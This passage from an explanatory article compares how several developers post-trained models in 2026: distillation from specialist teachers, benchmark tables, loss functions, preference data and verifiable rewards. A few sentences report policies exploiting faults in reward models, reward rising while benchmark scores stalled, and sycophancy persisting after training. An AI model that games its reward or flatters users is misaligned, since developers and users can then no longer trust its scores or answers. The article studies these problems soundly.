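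The teacher's scores are more precise than a checker's. Suppose the student starts the clips problem correctly, then wrongly writes that the girl sold 96 clips in May and adds 48 and 96 to get 144. GRPO would give every token in this answer the same negative advantage, including those in the correct opening. A good maths teacher would give a low probability to "96" but not to the addition that follows, which is correct for those numbers, so the penalty would fall mostly on the mistake. Xiaomi also adds an advantage based on the final result, such as GRPO's, so the student isn't limited to copying the teacher.

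| Test | Student before distillation | Best teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat the best available teacher on eight of the report's 12 tests. But Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain is too strong. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of its gap to the teacher. In creative writing, where no specialist was better than the student, the student's score fell by 3.9 points.

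### What a student can't learn from its own answers

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) says that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. He names DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as models trained by distilling specialist teachers into one student, and both developers' reports confirm it. DeepSeek trained its specialists with SFT and then GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for the company's previous model. Nvidia also used more than ten teachers and distilled twice, training some new teachers from the improved student in between. Lambert's book also lists Kimi K3, which used nine teachers, and GLM-5.

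Nvidia measured how much of each teacher's lead the student recovered, and found 88% on SWE-Bench Verified but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The reasoning teacher had trained on a large amount of data that the student had never seen. If the student hardly ever writes the kind of solution the teacher learned from this data, the teacher can rarely reward it.

A short round of SFT on the teacher's data can help with this. On BrowseComp, the student scored 31.0 and the teacher 51.0. Distillation alone raised the student's score to 33.0, but doing the SFT first raised it to 44.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, the SFT added only 0.4 points, so brief exposure to the teacher's style was evidently not enough there.

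The developers disagree about the loss function. The method above scores only the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made the updates noisy and often destabilised training, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Nvidia also tried comparing whole distributions, but got consistently worse results on some agent tasks. It suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable in contexts that the teacher would rarely reach itself. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model with four teachers, uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combines all the others into one category.

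Nvidia later changed its own version as well, replacing the teacher in the second distillation stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% current student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0005, the advantage is -6.9 with the teacher alone, which can produce a very large update, but only -0.22 with the mixture.

### Where preference labels remain

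No program can check whether an answer to the panicking presenter is kind. Nvidia's 2026 reports all describe some training on preferences for such qualities:

| Model | Where preference training comes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | a separate stage after verifiable rewards | instruction following, robustness and quality of interaction |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | several rounds for a chat teacher | chat |
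| Nemotron 3.5 Super | in the general reinforcement-learning stage, then for an alignment teacher | chat and agreement with human preferences |

The first row comes from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For Ultra, Nvidia noticed that larger policies were better at exploiting faults in the reward model, so it built a larger reward model that reasons before it compares two answers. After each round, the team looked for weaknesses in the policy's chat and prepared data to correct them, much as earlier laboratories did. It also added preference training for the teacher that specialised in instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep it from overfitting to its checkers.

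For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia collected new preference data. A reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model, and the reward was the answer's average score across separate criteria. The resulting teacher supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 30% in the second, because chat quality had improved more slowly than reasoning. The finished model scored 52.7 on Nvidia's own chat test, compared with 34.3 for the much larger Ultra. But it scored 12 points lower than Ultra on IFBench, and the two models differed in so many other ways that the new preference data can't fully explain either difference.

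DeepSeek uses far fewer human labels. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself scores answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains this judging with reinforcement learning too. The company says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The method resembles the self-rewarding models of 2024, so it raises the same worry that the model may miss the same errors when judging as it does when answering.

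The Nvidia recipes use preferences to train a reward model for reinforcement learning and, as described, don't use DPO to train the chat teachers. But Olmo 3 still relied on DPO in late 2025, and Lambert's talk still lists it with PPO and rejection sampling as an option for training on preferences.

### Data and algorithm when answers can be checked

A team training on checkable tasks still has to divide its effort between data and algorithm, but its data now consists of prompts, tests and working environments. Xiaomi reports that its coding agent kept improving as training used more environments, up to about 120,000, and also got better at mathematics and general reasoning. But more environments also meant more training, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new tasks and how much from extra updates.

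Olmo 3.1 shows the effect of extra updates more clearly. The team trained on the same prompts for about three times as many steps, and the average score rose by another 2.9 points. Scores had not fully levelled off when the team ran out of computing power. In Hou and colleagues' experiments with a learned reward model, by contrast, benchmark scores soon stopped rising while the reward kept increasing. The experiments differ in many ways, but a sound checker should be harder to exploit than a reward model, so a team using one can gain more from an algorithm that stays stable through a long run.

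Keeping this training stable takes a lot of engineering. A typical software task takes the model 93 minutes and 249 turns, according to Microsoft AI figures in Lambert's talk. If training continues in the meantime, the policy changes before the answer is finished. When training its agent teacher, Nvidia therefore discards answers from a policy more than one update old. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Two technical fixes reduced this mismatch by more than a factor of ten in Nemotron 3.5 Super. An uncorrected mismatch can ruin a training run, but a comparison of loss functions would not include either fix.

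These reports describe whole recipes, so they can't separate the effects of prompts and algorithm as precisely as the Tülu 2 experiments did. They do show a risk in concentrating on what a program can check. Olmo 3's chat score and MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing score both fell while most other scores rose, and Blank and colleagues found that verifiable rewards left Olmo 3's sycophancy in place. A developer who cares about such qualities has to keep measuring them during the later stages, and may need to keep some preference training alongside verifiable rewards, as Nvidia did.
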